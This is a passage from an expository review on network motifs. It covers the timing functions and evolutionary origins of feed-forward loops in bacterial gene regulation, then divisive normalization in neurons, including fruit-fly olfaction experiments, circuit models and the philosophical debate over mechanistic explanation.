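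Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon, in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, used a fluorescent protein to track the activity of *araBAD* and, for comparison, the *lac* genes, which digest lactose and which CRP activates directly. A chemical kept the *lac* repressor inactive, so the *lac* genes were under simple regulation. After a sudden rise in cAMP, the *araBAD* signal lagged the *lac* signal by about 13 minutes, reaching a fifth of its full level after about 32 minutes, compared with 19 for *lac*. After a sudden fall in cAMP, both signals declined without a lag and reached half their starting level after about 33 minutes.

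The two sets of genes differ in more than the loop, so other differences could explain part of the lag. The arabinose genes probably aren't just slow to respond in general, because that should also have caused a lag when the signal was switched off.

Kalir, Mangan and Alon, in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, tested the OR-like version with a closer control. They studied genes for the flagella with which the bacterium swims, and compared normal cells with mutants that lacked the gene for Y. Output turned on at the same time in both. After the signal ended, output fell to 70 percent in about 54 minutes in the mutants and about 120 minutes in the normal cells. The extra delay of over an hour therefore depends on Y.

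The galactose system is an incoherent type 1 loop. CRP activates *galE*, a gene for using galactose, and also activates the gene for GalS, which represses *galE*. In the 2006 study, Mangan and colleagues grew bacteria on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar. When the glucose ran out, CRP switched on and the cells kept growing on mannose. The researchers measured fluorescence every three minutes to find how long *galE* expression took to rise halfway from its baseline to its new steady level.

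| Condition | Time to reach half the steady level, in cell generations |
|---|---|
| Intact loop | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Loop with D-fucose, a chemical that releases GalS from the promoter | More than 1 |
| *galE* promoter without the main repressor binding site | About 1 |
| *lac* genes, which have no loop | More than 1 |

The intact loop was about three times as fast as the controls, and its output overshot before settling, as the model predicts. One weakness is that D-fucose and the missing binding site also interfere with GalR, a second repressor of *galE* that is outside the loop. The loop is still the better explanation, because CRP does not appear to regulate GalR, so GalR does not obviously explain why repression arrives late.

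These experiments show that the loops affect the timing of gene expression even when a cell's other interactions are present. The experiments did not measure growth or survival, so they don't show how much the timing benefits the cell.

### How much the wiring determines

In these three systems, the researchers already knew whether each arrow stood for activation or repression and how the inputs combined. For many other genes, researchers know only the wiring. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, doubted that wiring alone is much of a guide to function. They studied the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors each regulate the same two genes. They modeled the binding of proteins to DNA and the production of RNA and protein with about 30 equations.

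Ingram and colleagues tested five variants of the bi-fan, based on examples in yeast, with the same steady inputs and one-hour pulses. The variants differed in their signs or their gates. One passed its two inputs through as two outputs. Another, in which every arrow activates, worked as an AND gate that needed both inputs. With the same wiring and signs, the bi-fan worked as an OR gate when either transcription factor was enough to activate the genes. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, and that researchers also need rates or measurements over time to work out what a motif does.

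This is a strong argument against inferring function from a diagram without signs, but a weaker one against the claims about the feed-forward loop, which already specify the signs and the gate. The bi-fan also lacks the slower path that gives the feed-forward loop its timing, because each of its inputs reaches each output in a single step.

But the objection matters for motif counts. A count that ignores signs and gates groups loops that delay a response with loops that speed one up. Since feed-forward loops have several possible functions, naming one function does not explain the whole excess of these loops.

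Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied to this line of criticism by defining function more abstractly. In their models every gene is either on or off, and all genes update together according to fixed rules. Three genes have eight possible joint states. From each of these, the network ends up in a steady state or a repeating cycle, and all the states that lead to the same end form a basin. Ahnert and Fink measured how many different cycle lengths a wiring pattern can produce, and how far its states split into separate basins. The second measure is the basin entropy,

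S = −Σ s_i ln s_i,

where s_i is the share of all states in basin i. It is zero if everything leads to the same end.

The feed-forward loop allows 128 combinations of rules, and in every one of them all eight states lead to a single steady state. This happens because nothing regulates X, so X settles first, then Y, then Z. A three-gene feedback loop can produce cycles of length 1, 2, 3 or 6, and some of its rules give several basins. In one example, two basins contain one state each and two contain three each, so the basin entropy S is about 1.26.

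Ahnert and Fink then compared these measures with how common the 13 three-node patterns are in four networks, including the worm's nervous system. They went through the patterns in order and correlated the change in each measure from one pattern to the next with the change in Z-score. The correlation was −0.79 for basin entropy and −0.82 for the number of cycle lengths, so patterns that allow more complicated behaviour tend to be rarer.

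Their result shows that wiring alone constrains dynamics. But the property it identifies is too general to distinguish the functions that the bacterial experiments tested, since a loop that delays and a loop that accelerates both settle into one steady state. It also doesn't explain why the feed-forward loop is common, because patterns with only two arrows also have a basin entropy of zero and were not highly enriched in these networks. Basin entropy better explains why feedback loops are rare.

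In *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026) used a model of how strongly each protein binds to DNA to study what follows from knowing the signs and the gate. They proved that a coherent type 1 loop never speeds up the average response to a sudden change in signal, compared with simple regulation. The signs therefore fix the direction of the effect for sudden changes, but binding strengths determine its size and timing. With an AND gate, the expected delay at ON appeared over a substantial part of the range they examined. In other parts, neither step had an appreciable delay, and some extreme values gave a delay only at OFF. With an OR gate, both delays were minimal when the proteins bound about equally strongly. The incoherent loop gave a substantial speed-up only in a restricted part of the range.

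The loop's response also depends on how the signal changes. When Yang and colleagues varied the signal slowly, a coherent loop whose two activators cannot bind at the same time responded faster than simple regulation to the signal turning on, but still responded with a delay to its turning off.

Wiring alone thus guarantees only that X reaches Z by a short path and a longer one, and that nothing feeds back. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* attributes the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between those paths and to the logic at Z, neither of which a wiring diagram specifies. Knowing the signs and the gate is enough to make a prediction worth testing, and the predictions held in all three bacterial systems, but it is not enough to assign a loop one fixed function. The galactose loop speeds up *galE* when its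 inducer is absent and stops doing so when enough D-fucose is present, although the wiring is unchanged. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (Kaplan, Bren and colleagues, 2008) describes another possible role for the same type of loop, in which a gene's output does not simply rise or fall as its input gets stronger.

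## Whether feed-forward loops are common because they are useful

The bacterial experiments show that some feed-forward loops delay a response and others speed one up. The usual explanation for why the loops are common adds the historical claim that cells with this timing left more descendants, so selection preserved the loops more often than other patterns. According to Zimmer's *If our genes are wired like circuits*, Alon's group proposed that the loops must serve a useful function that natural selection had favoured.

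The rival explanation is that feed-forward loops are common because of how genomes grow and mutate. The loops may have become useful only later, or not at all. A Z-score cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and neither can a timing experiment, because both explanations are consistent with some loops having a function.

### How loops can arise without selection

A feed-forward loop can arise from two events, neither of which has to benefit the cell. Suppose gene X regulates gene Z, and a copying error duplicates X. The copy, Y, at first makes the same protein as X, so it regulates Z too. If a mutation then lets X's protein bind next to Y and regulate it, the three genes form a feed-forward loop. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* traces similar routes, in which gene duplication and new links turn a very simple graph into several common motifs.

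Gene duplication has supplied much of the material for regulatory networks. Sarah Teichmann and Madan Babu looked for related genes in the networks of *E. coli* and yeast, and estimated that duplication and later divergence could account for up to 90 percent of the regulatory links (reported in Holding, 2004). This estimate is for single links rather than whole loops, and it includes links that the copied genes gained as they diverged.

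New links also arise easily, because transcription factors recognize short stretches of DNA. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, consider a protein that recognizes eight DNA letters and still binds weakly if two of them are wrong. A random stretch of eight letters is such a weak site with probability

28 × (1/4)⁶ × (3/4)² ≈ 0.0038.

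In their model, a gene's regulatory region has 137 possible binding positions, and a transcription factor can bind in either direction. On average, each region therefore contains about one weak site for any given transcription factor by chance. If the positions are independent, about 65 percent of regions have at least one. A map that counted every weak site as a link would contain many loops that arose without selection.

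Evolutionary biologists call a by-product of this kind a spandrel, after the architectural term for the surface between neighbouring arches. *The Spandrels of Ecological Architecture* uses the ceiling of Bath Abbey as an example. Its spandrels are so richly decorated that they look like key components, but they are mainly a by-product of the arches. In 2006 Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde asked whether network motifs are spandrels too. They accepted that motifs are more common than chance predicts, but they cited two studies in which a motif's abundance did not reflect its adaptive value, and suggested that common motifs might be a side effect of how genomes grow and change. Valverde, Piñero and colleagues later used motifs as an example of spandrels in *The architecture of mutualistic networks as an evolutionary spandrel*. A by-product can gain a use later, just as builders can decorate a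 spandrel once it is there, so finding a present use for a loop does not refute this view.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Selection can favour the coherent type 1 loop for its delay only if cells live in an environment where a delayed response is beneficial. Dekel, Mangan and Alon worked out in 2005 what such an environment would look like. Their analysis depends on the fact that a cell uses resources to make a protein from the start of a signal, but benefits only once enough of the protein has accumulated.

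Kalisky, Dekel and Alon (2007), in *Cost–benefit theory and optimal design of gene regulation functions*, give a formula for the net gain from one signal of length D under simple regulation. If sugar is plentiful and the cost is proportional to the production rate, it reduces to

g(D) = b [D − (1 − e^(−aD))/a] − cD,

where c is the cost per minute of production, b is the benefit per minute once the protein has reached its steady level, and a is the rate at which the cell loses the protein. For the *lac* genes, measurements put c/b at 0.12. At that ratio, the genes are not worth switching on for signals shorter than about 10 minutes.

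A loop with delay T makes no output during signals shorter than T, and it responds to a longer signal as if the signal were T minutes shorter. Let p(D) be the share of signals that have length D. Ignoring the cost of making Y, the loop does better than simple regulation if

Σ p(D) g(D − T), summed over D > T, is greater than Σ p(D) g(D), summed over all D.

This inequality is a simplified derivation from the formula above, not the exact condition in the 2005 analysis.

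Suppose the protein has a half-life of 30 minutes, the cost c is half of the benefit b, and every signal lasts either 20 or 200 minutes. The loop has a delay of 20 minutes. Taking one minute of full benefit as the unit, a short signal costs a simply regulated cell 6.0 units and costs the loop nothing. A long signal earns 57.1 units with simple regulation and 47.4 with the loop. The average gain per signal then depends on the mix:

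| Share of signals that are short | Simple regulation | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.6 | 23.7 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 95% | −2.9 | 2.4 |

The loop does better than simple regulation once more than about 62 percent of signals are short. It does badly with signals of intermediate length. During a 60-minute signal, the simply regulated cell loses 2.5 units but the cell with the loop loses 6.1, because the loop starts late and then uses resources to make protein that has too little time to be useful. This fits Dekel, Mangan and Alon's conclusion that selection favours the loop where signal lengths vary widely and include both short and long ones. In Kalisky and colleagues' summary of the result, the ratio of cost to benefit must also not be too high.

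It is largely unknown whether *E. coli* lives in such an environment. Kalisky and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how long lactose pulses last in nature or how often they occur, and they propose to infer environments from circuits, which they call "inverse ecology". This is a good way to generate predictions, but if the loop is the only evidence that the cell encounters a mixture of short and long signals, that mixture cannot also be evidence for why the cell has the loop.

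The result also depends on the form of the model. Roselius, Langemann and colleagues, in *Modeling and analysis of a gene-regulatory feed-forward loop with basal expression*, studied a loop that helps the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* switch to using nitrate when oxygen runs out. This bacterium always makes some Y, which shortens the delay but adds a permanent burden. The researchers asked which background level of Y was best given this burden. When they modeled gene responses as linear, the net benefit varied linearly with the background level, so no intermediate level could be the single best one. They then tried saturating responses, which are realistic, and an intermediate optimum became possible. But revising a model until it can make the observed design optimal shows only that the design could be optimal.

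Even if selection did favour a loop, the delay may not have been the reason. Kalisky and colleagues suggest that a cell that makes Y only when X is active can make many copies of Y without the burden of constantly maintaining them, and large numbers vary proportionally less from cell to cell. *E. coli* constantly maintains only about 10 copies of the *lac* repressor, which is not part of a loop. In the maltose system, which is a loop, it makes up to a few hundred copies of the regulator MalT when needed. On this account, the delay is a drawback of an arrangement that makes regulation more reliable.

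### Evolving networks with and without selection

The null models used in motif counts randomize a finished network. Xiong and colleagues instead simulated the evolution of gene networks, so they could turn selection on and off. They took most parameters from yeast. Mutations could duplicate or delete genes, alter binding sites, and change how fast a gene's products are made and lost. They could also change which DNA sequence a protein recognizes and how strongly it binds. A mutant replaced the current network if its estimated fitness was higher. The estimates were noisy, so a slightly worse mutant sometimes replaced it, as can happen in a real population.

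Fitness depended on making an output protein at the right time. The protein was beneficial in an environment where the signal stayed on and harmful in one where the signal lasted only 10 minutes. The output gene needed two bound activators. It had an AND gate if these had to be two different proteins, but mutations could also give one protein two binding sites, letting it activate the gene alone.

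The simulated evolution reached high fitness in 25 runs and got stuck at lower fitness in 20. Coherent type 1 loops with an AND gate were common in the high-fitness runs but not in the others. The team then ran three controls, with 30 runs each:

- **No selection.** Every mutation was accepted.
- **No brief signals.** Selection favoured responding to a lasting signal and staying off without one.
- **Harmless brief signals.** Brief signals occurred, but responding to them cost no more than the production of the protein.

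AND-gated loops evolved much less often in all three controls. Most loops that appeared in the controls had other gates, and excluding weak binding sites removed most of these from the count. The researchers also added a binding site to the evolved loops so that one protein alone could activate the output. This slightly improved the response to lasting signals but worsened the response to brief ones by more, so overall fitness fell.

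These controls are stronger evidence than a Z-score because they test the rival explanation: duplication and chance binding sites were at work in every run, and they seldom produced the AND-gated loop on their own. The comparison with harmless brief signals also shows that selection for responding to a signal was not enough to produce it. The simulation shows that selection can produce the loop, but not that it did so in the ancestors of yeast or *E. coli*. It also recorded only whether a network contained at least one loop of the right type, so it does not directly explain why *E. coli* has so many.

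It is hard to identify what selection favoured, even for researchers who wrote the fitness function themselves. Xiong and colleagues meant to select only for a delay when the signal turned on, but the evolved networks still produced some output during brief signals, so selection also favoured shutting down quickly.

### The diamond

In many real cells, a signal reaches the output gene only through other genes. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran 238 further simulations in which the signal could not act on the output directly. AND-gated loops were again most common in the fittest networks, but a "diamond" also appeared, in which the signal activates two transcription factors and the output gene needs both. This is the bi-parallel pattern from the motif counts. Both routes have the same number of steps, but one of the two proteins breaks down faster and so reaches its steady level sooner. This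 difference gives the diamond a fast and a slow path, which the loop gets by having one route shorter than the other.

When Xiong and colleagues removed the brief external signals, leaving only noise from random bursts of gene expression inside the cell, AND-gated diamonds evolved even more often, while AND-gated loops did not evolve (excluding weak binding sites and loops embedded in diamonds). They suggest two reasons why diamonds handle this noise better. Internal bursts are mostly short, so the loop's longer delay is unnecessary. A false response in a diamond also requires two independent accidental bursts, whereas in a loop an accidental burst of one protein can trigger production of the other.

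The loop is therefore not the only solution to the filtering problem, and a small change in the problem makes a different pattern more likely. Diamonds are not over-represented in the gene networks of bacteria or yeast, though one might expect them to be common if they are easy to evolve. Xiong and colleagues point out that the simulation treats the external signal as a transcription factor. Maps of real gene networks leave such signals out, so they would not show a diamond with the signal at the top. This could explain the discrepancy, but testing it would require maps that include the signals.

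### Same behaviour, different wiring

Another simulation gave less support to the idea that function determines wiring. In *Unruly Motifs*, Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2006) evolved three groups of 80 abstract gene networks. The first group evolved to perform a single behaviour, the second to perform an additional one, and the third evolved at random. If the task shaped the wiring, networks with the same task should have had similar motifs, but motif frequencies differed more within the groups than between them.

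Individual networks contained significantly over-represented motifs, so Knabe and colleagues tested whether these affected fitness. They removed one edge from a network's most over-represented motif and compared the loss of fitness with the loss from removing an edge chosen from the whole network. The average losses were almost the same. They concluded that the way networks mutate can influence wiring more than selection does, especially when many wirings produce similar behaviour.

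This is a direct counterexample to inferring a function from a high Z-score. It is weaker evidence that motifs never matter, because the losses varied enormously between networks, and an average can hide a few motifs that were essential. Xiong and colleagues also argue that runs that reached high fitness should be analysed separately, which Knabe's group did not do. In Xiong and colleagues' own simulation, the runs that got stuck contained few AND-gated loops, so including them would have weakened the result. The tasks also differed. Filtering out a brief signal requires a fast path and a slow one, which only a few small patterns provide, whereas a task with many solutions has little effect on which patterns become common.

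### Independent origins

A large number of loops would be weak evidence of selection if most of them were copies of one ancestral loop. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested this possibility. They treated two loops as related if the genes in all three corresponding positions were duplicates, judged by sequence similarity. None of the 11 loops in their *E. coli* data, a smaller set than the 40 in the motif count, were related. In yeast, 43 of 48 loops had no relatives, and the other five formed a single family. Counting each unrelated loop as its own family gives 44 families, compared with about 47 expected by chance, so there was at most slight evidence of common descent.

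Conant and Wagner concluded that the repeated origin of gene circuits makes "a strong case for their optimal design". They also suggested that evolution might produce much the same circuits if it ran again.

Their data are evidence against the copying of whole loops, but not against duplication within a loop. In the earlier example, Y began as a copy of X. Two loops that arose this way from unrelated genes would count as having independent origins, even though duplication produced both.

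The repeated origin of feed-forward loops also doesn't show that they are useful. Silent units repeatedly arise independently in small artificial networks, yet they contribute nothing. Evidence of usefulness would be that loops arise and persist more often than they would without selection, but Conant and Wagner had no such comparison. They note that short binding sites let new links form quickly, which gives selection plenty of variation to act on, but this also makes it easier for loops to arise by chance.

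### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most informative evidence would be features that the two explanations predict differently. The signs of the arrows are less useful for this than they seem, because duplication can produce a coherent type 1 loop without any selection for filtering. In the duplication example, if X is an activator, then so is its copy Y, and all three arrows are activating.

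The gate at Z is a better test of whether the loops are common because they are useful. Y at first binds the same sites as X, so either protein can activate Z, which makes the gate an OR gate. An AND gate, in which Z needs both proteins, requires further mutations. The loops in Xiong and colleagues' controls also mostly lacked AND gates. If coherent type 1 loops in real cells have AND gates much more often than an evolutionary null model predicts, that would support selection for filtering. Testing this would require measuring the gate in many loops.

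Lesions in living cells could test whether a loop is useful now. Researchers could replace the loop with simple regulation that gives the same final output, then let the two strains compete. If the loop's benefit is filtering, the strain with the intact loop should win when most signals are short and lose when all are long. A lesion cannot show how the loop originated, but laboratory evolution might. Kalisky and colleagues propose evolving bacteria in environments where a signal comes in pulses. In earlier experiments at constant lactose levels, *E. coli* came close to the predicted best level of *lac* expression within a few hundred generations, although evolving new wiring could take much longer than adjusting expression.

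The case for selection is currently strongest for the coherent type 1 loop with an AND gate, for which a simulation has compared evolution with and without the proposed benefit. That result does not extend to incoherent loops or to loops with OR gates.

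## Divisive normalization, one computation with many mechanisms

Several different circuits seem to carry out divisive normalization, whereas the feed-forward loop is a single wiring pattern that can do several jobs. Normalization divides each neuron's drive by a constant plus the summed activity of a pool of neurons. David Heeger proposed this model in 1992 for neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. According to Wajnerman Paz's *Pluralistic Mechanism* (2017), Carandini and Heeger argued in 2012 that normalization is a canonical computation, used in many brain areas.

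### The equation

The response of neuron j is

R_j = g D_jⁿ / (sⁿ + Σ D_kⁿ)

D_j is the neuron's drive, the input that excites it. The sum runs over every neuron k in the pool, including neuron j. The constant g sets the highest possible response, usually in spikes (electrical pulses) per second, and the exponent n sets how steeply the response rises. The constant s keeps the denominator above zero. It is also the drive at which a neuron reaches half of g when the rest of the pool has no drive.

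Suppose g = 100, n = 2 and s = 10. A neuron with a drive of 20 responds at 100 × 400/(100 + 400), or 80, when no other neuron in the pool is active. If a second neuron in the pool also has a drive of 20, the first neuron's response falls to 100 × 400/(100 + 400 + 400), or about 44, although its own drive has not changed.

| Drive of the first neuron | Response alone | Response when a second neuron has a drive of 20 |
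|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 |
| 20 | 80 | 44 |
| 40 | 94 | 76 |
| 80 | 98 | 93 |

The middle column shows saturation, since doubling the drive from 40 to 80 adds only about 4 spikes per second. The last column shows suppression, which removes three quarters of the weakest response but only 6 percent of the strongest. The second neuron has the same effect as raising s from 10 to √(10² + 20²), or about 22. The first neuron therefore needs 2.2 times as much drive to reach any given response, but its maximum response stays the same.

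Normalization also makes a population's responses depend less on the strength of the stimulus. If two neurons have drives of 40 and 20, they respond at 76 and 19. If both drives double, the responses rise only to 79 and 20.

Heeger's model explains an effect called cross-orientation suppression. Many V1 neurons respond to bars of a particular orientation. A neuron that prefers vertical bars responds less to a vertical and a horizontal bar together than to the vertical bar alone. An older model, in which these neurons simply add up their inputs, does not predict this.

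More surprisingly, the model predicts that a stimulus that weakly excites the neuron when shown alone can suppress its response when shown with one that excites it more strongly. Let n = 1, and suppose that the pool responds fully to both stimuli, while the neuron responds fully to the first but only a fifth as much to the second. At strength 20, the second stimulus alone produces a response of 100 × 4/(10 + 20), or 13. The first stimulus alone, at strength 40, produces 80. Together they produce 100 × 44/(10 + 60), or 63, which is less than the first produces alone. Recordings from V1 show this switch from excitation to suppression.

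### Testing the equation on the fruit fly's sense of smell

Researchers have fitted versions of the equation to recordings from the retina, several visual areas and the auditory cortex. They have also used it for neurons that combine vision with the sense of balance, and for neurons that signal how much reward an eye movement will bring. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) found that normalization strengths in mice are distributed much as they are in cats and macaques. In most of these systems it is hard to change a neuron's own input without also changing the pool's.

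The fruit fly makes it easier to change a neuron's drive separately from the activity of the normalization pool. Each of its smell receptor neurons carries one type of odour receptor, and all the neurons of one type connect to the same small cluster in the brain, called a glomerulus. There they excite projection neurons, which pass the signal on. Inhibitory neurons link the glomeruli to one another. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, found "private" odours that activate only one type of receptor neuron. They also used a "public" odour, pentyl acetate, which activates many types but not the ones that connect to the two glomeruli they studied. They could therefore change a projection neuron's drive with the private odour and the activity of the pool with the public one.

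They first presented private odours alone, at a range of concentrations, and counted spikes over half a second in the receptor neurons and the projection neurons. The projection neurons' responses rose and saturated along a curve like the one in the table, with an exponent of 1.5. The researchers then tested 20 combinations of private and public odour concentrations on one glomerulus and a similar set on the other. Adding more pentyl acetate weakened the response to the private odour. Drugs that block receptors for GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, removed this suppression.

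Suppression could take several forms, so Olsen and colleagues compared them. Pool activity might add a term to the denominator, as in the normalization equation:

P = g R^1.5 / (R^1.5 + s^1.5 + q^1.5)

Here P is the projection neuron's response, R is the response of its receptor neurons and q is the strength of suppression. The equation with the extra term in the denominator fitted better than alternatives in which the pool scales down the whole output by the same fraction at every level of drive, or subtracts something, because weak responses lost a larger share than strong ones. q also grew in proportion to the total activity of the receptor neurons, which the researchers estimated from the electrical field in the antenna.

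The more demanding test used odours that had played no part in building the model. From measurements of only the activity of the glomerulus's own receptor neurons and the total activity in the antenna, the equation accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the projection neurons' responses in one glomerulus and 87 percent in the other. A curve that fit the original data only because it was flexible would not usually predict new data this well. The detailed evidence comes from only two glomeruli, although the researchers' analysis of older data on seven others suggests that these two are typical in their sensitivity to the pool.

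### What the division might be good for

Wajnerman Paz lists six proposed benefits of normalization, taken from Carandini and Heeger. Normalization may keep neurons sensitive across a wide range of inputs, make responses independent of irrelevant features such as contrast, and help later neurons read out a population's activity. It may also make stimuli easier to tell apart, let the strongest of several inputs dominate, and reduce redundancy.

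The argument about redundancy rests on the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that early sensory processing should make neurons' responses to natural stimuli as independent as possible. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, passed images through pairs of filters that respond to edges roughly as V1 neurons do. The two filters' responses were roughly uncorrelated, so the sign of one did not predict the sign of the other. But when one response was large, whether positive or negative, the other was more likely to be large too. Natural sounds showed the same dependence, but white noise did not. In a natural image, detailed regions alternate with blank ones, so filters that cover nearby places tend to respond strongly together.

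Adding and subtracting filter responses cannot remove this dependence. Schwartz and Simoncelli modeled the variance of one filter's response, given the responses L_k of its neighbours, as s² + Σ w_k L_k², where each weight w_k measures how strongly the two filters depend on each other. The natural remedy is to divide the squared response by this predicted variance:

R_j = L_j² / (s² + Σ w_k L_k²)

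This is the normalization equation with n = 2 and a separate weight for each member of the pool.

A small example shows how division removes the shared part. Suppose each filter's response is the local contrast, which is 1 or 10, multiplied by its own pattern value, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The squared responses are then 1 or 4 at low contrast and 100 or 400 at high contrast, so one filter's response reveals a lot about its neighbours'. In a large pool the pattern values average out, so the weighted sum of squared responses is about 2.5 times the squared contrast if the weights add up to one. With s² = 0.1, the normalized responses are 0.38 or 1.54 at low contrast and 0.40 or 1.60 at high contrast. Each filter still signals its own pattern value but reveals almost nothing about the shared contrast. With a pool of only two filters, dividing each by their combined activity would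 create a new dependence, because their normalized responses would add up to nearly one.

Schwartz and Simoncelli calculated the weights from collections of natural images and sounds, kept them fixed, and then simulated other researchers' experiments on real neurons. The model reproduced cross-orientation suppression and a finding that normalization models with a uniform pool had not reproduced: stripes surrounding a V1 neuron's preferred region suppress it more when they run parallel to the stripes inside. Edges in natural images tend to continue along smooth contours, so the responses of filters with the same orientation depend on each other more, and these filters receive larger weights. In the auditory nerve, a second tone likewise suppresses a response more when its frequency is close to the neuron's preferred frequency.

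This is better evidence than a fitted curve because the weights came from the environment, not the neurons. But the evidence is still limited. The researchers compared the model with example cells, rescaled its maximum response to match each one, and found mostly qualitative agreement. They also chose division because it suits this kind of dependence, and did not compare it with other operations that might reduce the dependence.

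Olsen and colleagues compared such rules for the fly by simulating projection neurons from the published responses of 24 types of receptor neuron to 176 odours. In the receptor neurons, a single component that mostly reflected stimulus strength accounted for 49 percent of the variance. In the simulated projection neurons, this share was 52 percent with saturation but no suppression by the pool, 25 percent with normalization, and 28 percent when the output was scaled down instead. Normalization and output scaling differed more when simple linear classifiers had to recognize individual odours. The classifiers did best with normalization, because scaling down the output left strong odours with weak responses in every glomerulus.

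Normalization was the best of the rules Olsen and colleagues tried for telling odours apart, but it differed little from its closest rival in how much it reduced redundancy. That reduction also depends on the stimuli. An earlier study had found that real projection neurons were not much less correlated than receptor neurons. Olsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow range of intensities in that study, which left little shared variation to remove, and partly to saturation, which makes responses more correlated.

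### Different ways to divide

In the fly, the inhibitory neurons act mainly on the endings of the receptor neurons, before the signal crosses to the projection neuron. Suppression leaves the maximum response unchanged because it reduces the input to the saturating step, not the output. The response saturates because the connection from receptor neuron to projection neuron weakens with heavy use, and because a projection neuron needs a short time to recover after each spike. Two terms in the same denominator therefore describe different physical processes. *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila* describes another, slower weakening of these connections, which adjusts the neurons' sensitivity according to recent stimuli. Interfering with GABA does not affect this slower weakening.

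A single cell could also divide through shunting inhibition. The change in voltage across a cell's membrane equals the incoming current divided by the membrane's conductance, which is how easily current leaks out. If inhibitory neurons open enough channels to double the conductance, an input that would have raised the voltage by 10 millivolts raises it by 5. The effect on spikes is less direct. There is also evidence against shunting inhibition as a general explanation, because blocking GABA-A, a main inhibitory receptor, in V1 leaves saturation and cross-orientation suppression intact.

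Cross-orientation suppression might instead happen because heavily used connections weaken. If the same connections carry signals about both stimuli, the second stimulus reduces their capacity to transmit the first. Schwartz and Simoncelli point out that this is unlikely to explain suppression by stimuli outside the region that excites the neuron, because those signals arrive through different connections.

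Heeger and Zemlianova (2020), in *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity*, describe a circuit that achieves division by reducing amplification. Cortical neurons receive many connections from one another, so a population can amplify its own input. In the simplest version of the model, a cell feeds back only on itself, and its voltage v settles where

v = bz + v/(1 + a).

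Here z is the input drive, b is a constant and a is the activity of a "modulator" cell that weakens the feedback. Solving for v gives v = bz(1 + a)/a. If a is 0.1, the feedback amplifies the input 11 times, and if a is 10, it amplifies it only 1.1 times. The modulator's activity depends on a second modulator cell with activity u, which tracks the pool:

a/(1 + a) = √u, and u = b²(s² + Σ w_k z_k²)

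Substituting these gives v = bz/√u. The firing rate in the model is v², which equals z²/(s² + Σ w_k z_k²), the normalization equation. Strong input to the pool reduces the amplification, and no part of the circuit computes the quotient directly.

Heeger and Zemlianova designed their equations to settle at this point, so the result shows that such a circuit is possible, not that V1 contains it. They cite separate experimental evidence that V1 amplifies weak inputs more than strong ones. The model also reproduces features of V1 activity that no static formula can, such as faster responses to high-contrast stimuli and rhythmic activity at about 30 to 80 cycles per second. The agreement is only qualitative, because the researchers had not yet fitted the model to recordings.

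### Why some neurons normalize more than others

The simplest equation gives every neuron the same denominator, but real neurons differ widely in how strongly they normalize. Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, studied this variation in a simulated network of spiking neurons. A layer representing V1 feeds a second layer representing a higher visual area, either V4 or MT. The second layer has strong excitatory and inhibitory connections among its own neurons but no built-in division.

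They showed the network two images, first separately and then together, and calculated a normalization index for each neuron:

index = (response to image 1 + response to image 2) / response to both

A neuron that adds its responses to the two images has an index of 1. One that responds at 30 to the first image, 20 to the second and 25 to both together has an index of 2. Most of the simulated neurons had an index between 1 and 2, and their range was similar to that of neurons recorded in macaques.

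The index depended mainly on inhibition. Neurons with strong normalization received relatively more inhibitory current when the two images appeared together, while differences in excitatory current explained much less. Inhibitory current varied more among neurons than excitatory current did, partly because individual inhibitory connections were stronger and inhibitory neurons differed more in firing rate. When Song and colleagues weakened the connections within the second layer, the neurons became much more alike.

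The model also reproduced a finding that did not obviously follow from its design. In both the model and the macaque recordings, neurons with similar indices tended to fluctuate together from trial to trial, even after accounting for similar stimulus preferences. This result depends on the state of the network, since the pattern of shared fluctuations was qualitatively different when the simulated neurons fired in synchronized waves. Song and colleagues also report that strongly normalizing neurons encode information more efficiently, and that networks with more varied normalization carry more information about the stimuli. If so, the variation is useful and not just noise around an ideal value.

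### Whether the mechanism does the explaining

Philosophers call a function multiply realized when different physical mechanisms carry it out. Normalization is a natural candidate, and it has become a test case for what counts as an explanation in neuroscience. In 2011 the philosopher David Kaplan proposed that a computational model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the underlying mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

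Chirimuuta objected in 2014 that this leaves out a distinct kind of explanation. The circuits that carry out normalization differ, so no one standard circuit can explain why it is so widespread. Chirimuuta explains it instead by the demands the circuits share. On this account, researchers work out what information a neural system has to transmit, find the operation that would transmit it most efficiently, and compare that operation with what the neurons do. Even without biological detail, researchers can use the explanation to predict what would happen under different conditions. If the statistics of the input changed, for example, the best normalization would change too. Chirimuuta's example comes from *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization* (Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001), where the parameters of normalization adjust to recent visual input.

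Kaplan replied in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* that this conclusion rests on confusions about the scope of mechanistic explanation and about why multiple realization matters. The point about scope seems right, since an account of how inhibition produces normalization in the fly can succeed even though V1 does it differently. But separate accounts for each system would not answer Chirimuuta's question of why so many systems have arrived at the same operation.

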